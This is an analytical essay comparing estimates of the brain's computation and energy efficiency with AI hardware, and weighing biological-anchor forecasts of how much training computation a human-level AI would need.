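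*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more than current AI hardware. The gap is wider in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) because it assumes a higher figure for the brain, 10¹⁸ operations a second at about 25 watts. On that assumption, the graphics chips of 2012 were six to seven orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, and Rubin would be a little over four orders of magnitude less efficient.

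The brain's lead in efficiency also depends on the precision of the numbers. Rubin does 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in training with 8-bit numbers, more than four times its 16-bit speed. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this cuts its lead from 29 times to about 7. Eight bits may be a fair basis for comparison, since one estimate is that the strength of a synapse holds only about 4.7 bits of information. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses that estimate, counts one operation per signal, and gets 3.5 to 35 × 10¹² operations per joule for the brain. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey it draws on do fewer than 3.5 × 10¹² operations per joule, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers come close to that figure or pass it.

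All these chip figures are peak speeds, and chips run slower on real work. For the H100, the leading Nvidia chip of 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, a quarter of the best case. They also double the chip's power for supporting electronics and double it again for cooling. Corrections like these could make the gap several times wider, but that is still very small compared with the uncertainty about how much the brain computes.

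### The least energy a computer can use

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. When a computer wipes a bit, the information doesn't vanish but passes into the surroundings as heat. The Landauer limit gives the least heat this can produce:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, and 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

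How many FLOP that allows depends on how many bits each FLOP erases. Carlsmith gets about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each erases one bit, 10²¹ for 8-bit arithmetic, and 10¹⁹ for the multiplying circuits in current chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is 10 to 100 times the last figure. A brain running on 20 watts can't be doing that much ordinary digital arithmetic unless its circuits are far more efficient than today's.

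This doesn't refute their estimate, because a brain need not work by erasing bits as a chip does. In theory, a computer can do very complex calculations while erasing almost no bits. Most of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that the brain's bit erasures far outnumber the FLOP needed to match it. He finds this likely, but he doesn't consider the limit a clean upper bound.

The conversion from bits to FLOP also affects claims about how close the brain comes to the physical limit on energy efficiency. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) uses a theory that groups neurons into spheres to calculate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and concludes that its energy efficiency may reach 79% of what Landauer's principle allows. At 20 watts, that percentage requires each FLOP to erase around 900 bits.

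### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the best a practical machine of its size could do. If so, matching it would take most of the hardware improvement that is still possible, and AI could not become enormously more efficient soon after reaching the human level.

Cannell first raises the minimum energy for a switch above the Landauer limit, which applies to a switch that is either infinitely slow or wrong half the time. A useful switch needs about 0.1 electronvolts if it can tolerate errors and about 1 electronvolt if it must be reliable, or roughly 6 to 60 times the limit. Cannell then treats a wire as a row of switches, each about a nanometre long and using that minimum whenever a bit passes. The brain's fibres carry around ten bits a second on average, which adds up to between 0.1 and 1 watt over their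 whole length.

Cannell also estimates the energy used by synapses, treating each signal as a multiplication at about 8-bit precision, done with a flow of charged particles. Because the flow is noisy, this precision takes about 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. This adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts, so Cannell concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size.

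The same reasoning explains why neurons are so slow. They fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at around a billion cycles a second. Energy use rises in proportion to speed, so a brain-like machine that uses 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would use 10 megawatts at a billion, enough to make it hotter than the surface of the sun if it were packed into the volume of a brain.

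Cannell's own estimate of the minimum for wires and synapses together is 0.2 to 2 watts, so the brain could be using anything from 5 to 100 times the power it needs. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption of 8-bit precision. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise, which could lower the minimum for a typical synapse by several orders of magnitude, but argues that the precise ones dominate the total.

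A deeper objection is that the argument assumes the brain's way of doing things is necessary. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes makes this point against a similar claim. A long nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to carry a bit from one place to another, but moving a bit doesn't require erasing anything. He also quotes Carlsmith's finding that a typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT, the unit of heat in Landauer's formula, and doubts that each spike does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work.

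Cannell would reply that both brains and chips lose energy along their wires, and that the known alternatives are impractical. Light can carry signals with much less loss, but optical components are about a thousand times too large for the short connections inside a chip, and superconducting wires need extreme cold. This supports his conclusion as a forecast about ordinary hardware, but it doesn't show that a mind needs so much wiring. Byrnes thinks that the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, is mainly a workaround for slow nerve signals, and that a computer would have little use for it.

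The share of the brain's energy that goes to communication is uncertain. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) cites analyses that put it at more than half. AI Impacts is confident only that it is at least 10%.

### How much better silicon can get

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. If that continued, chips would close the 29-fold gap in about ten years if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the gap is larger and chips would need 44 years.

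More of the recent gains in efficiency come from computing with shorter numbers. Epoch AI gives the H100 up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers, and Rubin's 1.7 × 10¹² is only about a quarter better. Rubin's performance improved much more at 8 and 4 bits. Designers can't keep shortening the numbers for long, so this source of progress will run out.

Cannell expects the other sources of improvement to run out too. A transistor in a 2021 graphics chip used a few hundred electrons per switch. In theory one electron would be enough, which suggests room for about two orders of magnitude of improvement. After allowing for the wires, Cannell thinks the practical gain is closer to one order of magnitude.

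Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come to a similar view from the history of the industry. They attribute the roughly threefold gain in speed from Nvidia's A100 to its H100 to 50% more transistors in the same area, 40% faster clocks, and 50% more operations per transistor in each cycle. They expect gains in density and clock speed to slow, since chipmakers forecast smaller gains in density and clock speeds have stayed between 1 and 5 gigahertz since the mid-2000s. Better circuit design looks more promising, because the H100 uses about 80,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle. Even so, a further 50% gain every three years would give only a sevenfold improvement in fifteen years.

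Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider energy the harder problem. A chip switches off the current in a transistor by lowering the voltage, and at room temperature each tenfold cut in current requires a drop of at least 60 millivolts. Transistors that operate below a certain voltage therefore leak current when they are meant to be off. Changing the material of an ordinary transistor does not remove this limit. They give less than a 1% chance that transistors will become 100,000 times more efficient within twenty years.

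A further improvement of one or two orders of magnitude would be about enough to match the brain if the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but far too little if it does 10²⁰. Based on their own figure, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more than 99% sure that if machines become as cheap as human workers by 2043, it will be because those machines need far less computation than a brain.

### Memory and the cost of moving data

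Most of the data a graphics chip needs sits in separate memory, and the arithmetic units can't use it until it arrives. Carlsmith leaves this delay out of his estimates on purpose. He assumes enough memory and fast enough connections to keep every arithmetic unit busy, and warns that real computers may fall well short of this.

Rubin can read 22 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. A connection strength stored as a 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so the chip can fetch 11 × 10¹² of them a second. If a model uses each one once, for a multiplication and an addition, the chip does 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about half of one per cent of its advertised 4 × 10¹⁵. The advertised rate is four times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, but the rate in this case is about a forty-fifth of that figure.

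Fetching data takes energy as well as time. Cannell considers a brain-sized network whose connection strengths, 10¹⁵ bits in total, are stored in memory three centimetres from the processor. Reading them all a hundred times a second would use about 300 kilowatts. The brain doesn't have to fetch connection strengths, because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it. Only the neurons' signals have to travel, and there are about 10,000 connections for each neuron sending them.

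Chips get round the problem by batching, which means processing many inputs together so that each number fetched from memory does more work. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token, a word or part of a word, as

energy per token ≈ (m × b + k) ÷ b

where b is the number of inputs in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the model's parameters, and m is the energy of the arithmetic for each input. If loading costs 100 times as much as the arithmetic, a single input costs 101 units of energy, but in a batch of 100 each costs only 2. The drawback is that every input waits longer for its answer.

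Language models can already use less energy per word than people if the chips serve many users at once, which is called batching. A person speaks about 200 words a minute on a 20-watt brain, or 6 joules a word. Olin-Ammentorp finds that the 12 models he examined, running on Nvidia chips, typically use less than that. This comparison understates the brain's efficiency, because the brain is also seeing, hearing and running a body. The chips also need batching to reach their efficiency, while the brain uses 6 joules a word with a single stream of thought.

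The amount of memory a mind needs is as uncertain as its computing rate. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. A Rubin chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing that much would take about 200 to 2,000 of them. Large simulations have already run short of memory. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the connections of a simulated brain. He didn't have that much, so he had the computer work out the brain's anatomy again at every step.

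Byrnes thinks a mind could be far smaller. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of information a language model contains, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. At that rate, the whole cortex would need roughly 10 gigabytes. He later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. Rubin could hold all 100 gigabytes and read through them 220 times a second.

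In a reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Cannell objects that squeezing knowledge into less space makes it slower to use. A compact model has to use nearly all its parameters for every answer, while the brain has many more connections and uses few of them at a time. Graphics chips exploit this poorly because they are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, including the zeros. Cannell estimates that they would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run a brain that makes only 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. Byrnes answers that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, seems to do at least about as much thinking per FLOP as the brain's language areas. His comparison doesn't settle the matter, because it rests on a guess about how long a thought takes.

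If Cannell is right, the number of chips a mind needs depends on memory rather than arithmetic. He estimates that a single graphics chip of 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at human speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory the network needs. Running one mind would take about a thousand linked chips, which could then run a thousand copies of it with almost no extra hardware. That setup is much better suited to a learner that can divide its experience among copies than to one that has to go through it in order.

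## The computation in one human upbringing

Multiplying the brain's rate of computation by the length of an upbringing gives the computation that turns an infant into a competent adult. Cotra did this in 2020, using the same 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as Carlsmith and the billion seconds she allows for a person to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

She calls this the lifetime anchor. It was not an enormous amount even in 2020, since Google DeepMind had already used about a tenth as much to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Byrnes quotes Cotra as pricing 10²⁴ FLOP at about $10 million in 2019.

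Cotra expected a machine to need more computation than a brain to learn, so she multiplied the anchor by an inefficiency factor with a median of 1,000, which raises the total to 10²⁷ FLOP. The factor is a probability distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side. If a human lifetime is the right comparison, she thinks there is an even chance that a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation would be enough, but the requirement could be far higher. She says she chose the median "somewhat arbitrarily", but gives four reasons for putting it well above 1.

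### Why Cotra multiplies by a thousand

The most concrete reason is that three existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets, and none was close to transformative. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra converts into about 100 billion subjective seconds, or a hundred lifetimes of reading. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, had 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar had 10,000.

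These ratios differ from inefficiency factors because the models were much smaller than a brain. AlphaStar used 10²³ FLOP over 10,000 lifetimes of experience, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per subjective second, a hundred-thousandth of the brain's 10¹⁵. Its inefficiency factor was therefore about 0.1. AlphaStar learned only one game, so this doesn't show that a general mind could develop with as little computation. But poor sample efficiency leads to very large amounts of computation only when the network is also large.

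By Cotra's argument about model size, a model that does more computation per subjective second might also need more experience. In the neural networks of 2020, the training data needed grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra expects a transformative model to do ten times as much computation per subjective second as a brain. Such a model would have about ten times as many parameters and need about ten times as much experience, so its total computation would be about a hundred times as large.

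That accounts for two of Cotra's three orders of magnitude, but the same reasoning can give a much larger estimate. When she applies it to a whole network, without starting from a human lifetime, she gets a median of 10³¹ FLOP even for the tasks with the quickest feedback. Anyone who trusts the trend enough to use it this way has little reason to use the lifetime anchor.

Cotra also draws on a brief comparison that Paul Christiano, a researcher who advised her, made between artificial devices and their biological counterparts. The artificial devices tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thinks a brain's FLOP/s resembles the energy needed to run something, while the computation in a whole upbringing resembles the energy needed to make it. The two ranges meet at a factor of 1,000.

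This is a loose analogy. *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that human designers might do better than the blind chance of evolution, or might do worse, since many biological processes are still far beyond human technology. Looking at examples is a reasonable way to choose a starting point when nothing better is available. But the examples are measured in energy, and it isn't obvious that they have any bearing on how many operations a learning method needs.

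Cotra's remaining reason is that babies may inherit some understanding of what faces look like, how languages work, and how objects move and where their edges are. Even if engineers could easily give a machine the same advantages, they might need some trial and error to do it, or the machine might have to spend time catching up. This catch-up time would be closer to a fixed addition than a multiplier, so it would matter less in a long training run.

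The reasons also overlap. A model will need more data partly because it starts without any knowledge of objects, so giving each reason its own multiplier would exaggerate the total. Cotra avoids this by making one overall judgement, but readers then can't tell how much of the factor of 1,000 comes from each reason.

### Why she gave the anchor 5%

Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors, in her forecast and gave the lifetime anchor the least weight, about 5%. The medians of the other five range from 10³¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The highest is her estimate of all the computation animal brains have performed since the first neurons evolved.

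She saw two ways the lifetime anchor could be right. A network thousands of times smaller than the brain might be enough if it could learn from feedback that arrived within a few seconds. Alternatively, researchers might, within two to five years, build a brain-sized network that needed far less data than existing trends suggested. Both seemed unlikely to her. A tiny network would have to be much more efficient than anything natural selection had produced, and she knew of no quick way to improve learning so much.

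Her other objection was economic. Even after she multiplied by 1,000, the distribution implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar's computation would already have been enough, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have bought the additional computation needed. Many companies could have spent that much, and she expected that one of them would have done so if it would have produced a machine able to transform the economy.

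Cotra therefore ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the total probability and moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, the computation in ten thousand human upbringings. Both medians appear in summaries of her work, including Epoch AI's.

She also thought the anchor implied an implausibly sudden change. AI's contribution to the economy would have to jump straight from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions, and technologies usually improve more gradually.

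The economic argument is good evidence about methods that companies already had, but much weaker evidence about a method that nobody had discovered, which is the case Byrnes considers.

### Byrnes's case for a factor below 1

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm but haven't yet worked it out. He also assumes that researchers will eventually find it, and that no other approach produces transformative AI first. He says he doesn't exactly believe all this, but assumes it to see what would follow.

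If he is right, the fact that no company had built such a machine by 2020 proves nothing, because no company could have run an unknown algorithm, however much it spent. The data needs of GPT-3 and AlphaStar would also be irrelevant, because a machine that learns as a brain does should need about as much experience as a brain.

If the machine and the brain need the same number of subjective seconds, the ratio between their rates of computation must equal the ratio between their lifetime totals. Cotra's comparison with nature conflicts with this because it gives the two ratios different ranges. Byrnes notes that 1,000 falls between the ranges, but he rejects both as double counting, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's work into computer operations.

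He is right about the arithmetic needed to simulate neurons. If a simulation at Carlsmith's level of detail reproduces how the brain learns, its inefficiency factor is 1 by definition, and any further multiplier needs a separate justification. One possible justification is that engineers may lack the right software, which Carlsmith's estimate assumes they have. If their learning method needs ten times as much arithmetic to learn the same thing, Carlsmith's figure does not include the extra arithmetic. The double-counting objection is therefore valid only against Cotra's comparison with nature.

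Byrnes also argues that the factor should be well below 1, since a program could run the brain's learning algorithm without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer to do so by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. Because chips are so much faster than neurons, a programmer could also use methods unavailable to evolution, such as long sequential calculations.

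But a direct program for multiplication can leave out so much because people understand multiplication completely and can describe it briefly. Byrnes assumes that learning has an equally short description. Some of the brain's small adjustments may be side effects of using living cells, but others may be the learning itself, and a program would still have to make those in some form. Byrnes suggests a 100-fold reduction, which would lower the lifetime anchor to 10²² FLOP, but the size of that reduction is a guess.

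Dividing Byrnes's figure for the brain by the full factor of 100 could count part of this saving twice. His figure is lower than Carlsmith's partly because he allows less arithmetic per signal, and some of the arithmetic he leaves out covers biological detail that a direct program could omit.

Byrnes expects a factor well below 1 only after people have spent a few years improving the software, so the first machine to go through a whole upbringing might need more computation than the anchor suggests. He still thinks it plausible, meaning a chance of more than about 25%, that training would cost less than $10 million. A developer would also have to pay for failed attempts. Byrnes expects many small experiments but as few as one or two full-length training runs, because he believes GPT-3 needed only one.

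### If nobody finds the brain's algorithm

Byrnes and Cotra mostly answer different questions. Cotra asks how much computation a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020 and a few years of further work. Byrnes asks how much it would need with a method that did not exist, and he wonders whether "disagree" is the right word for their difference. His low factor holds only if someone discovers that method. If it does not hold, the consequences depend on which of his assumptions is wrong.

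If deep neural networks reach general competence first, their requirements are the relevant ones, and their need for large amounts of data is again a reason for a factor above 1. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats a similar scenario as the most likely way for his low estimates to be wrong. In it, researchers miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

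Even then, the factor would shrink as algorithms improved. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while the forecast had allowed for annual gains of about 30%. Six years of threefold gains multiply to about 700, almost enough to cancel Cotra's 1,000. This assumes that efficiency gains on the tasks developers train for carry over to everything an adult can do, which is far from certain.

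Alternatively, the brain's algorithm might be too complicated for people to understand. Byrnes calls this possibility a "Rube Goldberg machine", a contraption with many interacting parts and no simple principle behind it. Researchers might still find a working algorithm by automated search, but the total computation would then have to include the search. The search might also find an algorithm quite unlike the brain's, in which case a human upbringing would not be a good guide to how much computation that algorithm needed.

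The anchor would also be too low if much of human competence came from evolution rather than from learning after birth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that the genome is too small for this, since it holds only a few billion bits, many of them repetitive. They find it implausible that so little information could usefully contain the results of far more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime.

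The genome's size limits how much information a baby can inherit, but not how much work it took to find that information. A six-digit code for a safe fits on a scrap of paper, but someone without the paper might have to try a million combinations. In one of her other anchors, Cotra imagines a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. Her median estimate is still about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, because she assumes that each attempt to improve those parameters would take years of subjective time to evaluate.

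The small genome supports the lifetime anchor only if people can work out its useful parts without repeating evolution's search. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that people could pass on what they know, including what they learn from genetics. Byrnes similarly thinks a small team could find the necessary settings with some trial and error. That seems reasonable for broad features, such as how fast different parts of the network learn, but it is harder to judge for whatever makes babies interested in faces and speech.

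### The same method with a higher brain figure

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the lifetime anchor is likely to be correct, because people really do become competent with one lifetime of experience. But they put the brain's rate at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Thirty years at those rates comes to between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and they use the higher figure:

10²¹ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10³⁰ FLOP

Their estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP is a million times Cotra's anchor of 10²⁴, entirely because of their brain figure, so the earlier doubts about that figure apply in full to the estimate. They do not add an inefficiency factor. At their 2023 price of $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip doing 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, the training would cost about $700 billion, compared with about $700,000 for Cotra's anchor.

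Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also make a second, much higher estimate. The chipmaker Cerebras had calculated that 1,000 of its machines could take about a year to train a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although the machine speed they give implies only about 1.6 × 10²⁶. They then multiply by 1,000 because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones, by 10,000 because a person takes in more data than Cerebras had assumed, and by 10 to undo a shortcut that skips most of the network's connections. The result is 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

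The factor of 10,000 for data is the weakest step. It assumes that about a million nerve fibres each carry 100 bits a second into the brain, for 16 hours a day over 30 years. That gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits, compared with 5 × 10¹² for GPT-3's training text. But GPT-3 runs its whole network once per token, which is about 16 bits. Multiplying the computation by the ratio of bits therefore implies that a machine would run its whole brain-sized network about six million times a second to process its sensory input.

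A brain doesn't appear to do anything like this much computation. Spread over thirty years, 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP is a rate about 80,000 times the highest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for the brain. They suggest that the Cerebras estimate is higher because it reflects the delays of real hardware, and they consider it more likely to be close to the truth. The way they count sensory data seems a better explanation. Much of what the eyes send hardly changes from one moment to the next, and a machine could process it with far less computation than text. Their estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP applies the lifetime anchor more faithfully, even for someone who accepts everything they say about neurons.

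### The cost of training compared with running

A total in FLOP is easier to interpret when compared with the computation needed to run the mature mind. Byrnes points out that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work, since the brain runs at roughly the same rate throughout.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, puts training at 10³⁰ FLOP and running the finished system at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in a footnote. The computation used for training could therefore run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each.

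The table applies that calculation to the other estimates.

| Estimate | Training, in FLOP | Running, in FLOP/s | Years of work for the same computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's 20-year-old engineer, with the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²³ | 10¹⁵ | 20 |
| Lifetime anchor with a factor of 1 | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ | about 30 |
| Cotra's median factor, with her usual running rate | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁶ | about 3,000 |
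| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ | about 30 |
| Karnofsky | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 300 million |

Karnofsky uses the same total for training computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, but their ratios of training to running computation differ by a factor of ten million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume a huge mind that learns for thirty years, while Karnofsky assumes a small one that needs the equivalent of ten million human upbringings. If a second of learning takes about as much computation as a second of work, the ratio measures how much experience the learner needs.

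Part of the gap comes from Karnofsky's choice of numbers. At Cotra's usual 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the same training computation could run the model for about three million years of work, still 150,000 times the figure for an engineer. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a newer estimate that is also very high. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If training had occupied that hardware for three months, the same computation would provide at least 2.5 million years of human-speed work for every million copies.

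Byrnes has no great explanation for the difference, beyond saying that "different algorithms are different". He discusses an explanation from the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that people stop learning too early for the size of their brains. In 2022, DeepMind found that the best use of a fixed training budget was to give its language models about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, a person would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens at that ratio, or about 20 million years of reading. People would die of other causes long before then, so evolution could not have extended learning that far.

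Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He believes the brain's memory is much smaller than the number of synapses suggests, and that the rule for language models probably doesn't apply to the cortex. He also notes that people's skills often level off, whereas a brain with far too little training should keep improving.

His 2024 correction to the post weakened his point about memory. He had estimated how much useful information an adult stores, but he now thinks a learner benefits from much more capacity than that, because it can then track many possibilities, most of which will turn out to be wrong. The rule for language models concerns capacity, so the number of synapses may be a better guide than the amount stored. The levelling off is not decisive either, because large networks also improve more slowly as they train, and ageing makes it hard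 to see what a human brain could learn with more time.

Inheritance could also explain some of the gap. The engineer's twenty years leave out what evolution contributed, while a neural network starts from random parameters. If we added all the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor to the engineer's total, the ratio would rise from 20 to about 3 × 10¹⁸. Nobody knows how much of that computation a machine would need, but even a minute share would more than account for Karnofsky's figure.

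Developers also have an economic reason to train machines for longer. An engineer's education produces one engineer, while a trained model can be copied as often as the hardware allows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that even a $700 billion training bill might add only about $10 to the cost of each hour of work, if the model worked for tens of billions of hours. A developer can therefore afford to keep training for a small improvement long after a person would have had to start work, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily show that the machine is a poor learner. Some of the extra training may make it better than a competent adult or teach it many occupations at once.

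If the ratio is 20, hardware that can just run one mind at human speed could also raise one in about twenty years. Byrnes thinks a gaming computer could probably run such a mind, so he concludes that people could train one from scratch on equally ordinary hardware. If the ratio is 300 million, the same computer would need 300 million years, and finishing within a year would take enough hardware to run 300 million minds.

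## How much experience a machine learner needs

Cotra points out that professional StarCraft II and Dota 2 players generally reach that level after a few years of training. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 7,000 years of Dota 2. Training with such poor sample efficiency was feasible only because both networks were small.

### Lifetimes of data

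Cotra's 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 are lifetimes of non-stop reading, at about three tokens a second. Children get far less language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) notes that a child can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. If four tokens make about three words, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens were more than 2,000 times that many words.

Later models have trained on much more. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, reports that it trained Qwen3, the family of language models it released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens.

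| Learner | Experience in training | Lifetimes, by Cotra's conversion | Multiple of a child's 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | 100 | 2,250 |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | 7,000 years of Dota 2 | 200 | – |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 400,000 years of StarCraft II | 10,000 | – |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens | 12,000 | 270,000 |

According to Warstadt and colleagues, language models usually train on three or four orders of magnitude more words than a child receives. For Qwen3, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. Some of this extra text taught the model things no child learns, since Qwen3 covers 119 languages and far more facts than any person knows. Children also get a great deal of experience that isn't words. The ratios therefore show how differently people and models learn, but they don't measure how much data a machine would need to learn only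 what a person knows.

The amounts are much closer for images. CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches pictures to descriptions, trained on 400 million captioned images. A child who took in three frames a second for twelve waking hours a day would see that many before turning nine. But most of the child's frames would show the same few rooms, and hardly any would come with a caption. Sutskever told Patel that he could recognise cars well by the age of five, even though a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

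### The cost of waiting for feedback

Cotra's main forecast does not start from a human lifetime. It estimates how much experience a large neural network needs from the size of the network and the time it waits for feedback:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points, where a data point is one attempt long enough for the learner to find out how well it did. Cotra takes K to be about 1,700 and α to be about 0.8, based on earlier experiments with neural networks.

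Her central network runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. She expects such a network to do somewhere between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter each second, and settles on a ratio of about 30, which gives it 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The number of data points is then

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴

or about two for each parameter. If every data point takes one second, the network needs 650,000 lifetimes of experience and 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If every data point takes a year, it needs about 20 trillion lifetimes and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. The network and the number of attempts are the same in both cases. Only the length of each attempt has changed.

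Cotra did not know which horizon would turn out to be right, so she divided the possibilities into three ranges.

| Horizon | Range | Midpoint | FLOP at the midpoint, from the central values | Cotra's median, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

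Her medians differ from the simple products because she combined a wide probability distribution for each factor. The medians span seven orders of magnitude, six of which come from the change in horizon. She gave the short range a 20% probability, the medium range 30% and the long range 15%, and divided the rest between her other anchors and the chance that none of them was enough.

A language model gets feedback on every token, but Cotra considered a horizon of a year because she thought a transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person does. The standard training procedure makes the same kind of small adjustment after every example, and its sample efficiency had not improved dramatically in decades of use. She therefore expected engineers to use meta-learning, which means training a network to be good at learning. Finding out which of two networks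 learns better requires letting both learn something and then comparing the results. In natural selection, that comparison happened about once a generation, which for most of our ancestors meant several months or years.

Cotra works through a smaller case, a network that can master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Learning a game takes a few hours of play, so she sets the horizon at one hour. She assumes the network needs to be bigger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. Nobody had built such a network, and Cotra thought this was because the skill wasn't worth that much money.

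There are several ways to shorten the wait for feedback. Small children brush their teeth for an adult's immediate approval rather than to prevent later dental problems, and human trainers can likewise reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Sometimes the slow part of a task is also simple. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes because its quick fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

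Most jobs mix short and long horizons, and the amount of computation needed for training depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on from one second up to 32 years. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% lengthens the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the training computation by about 150,000.

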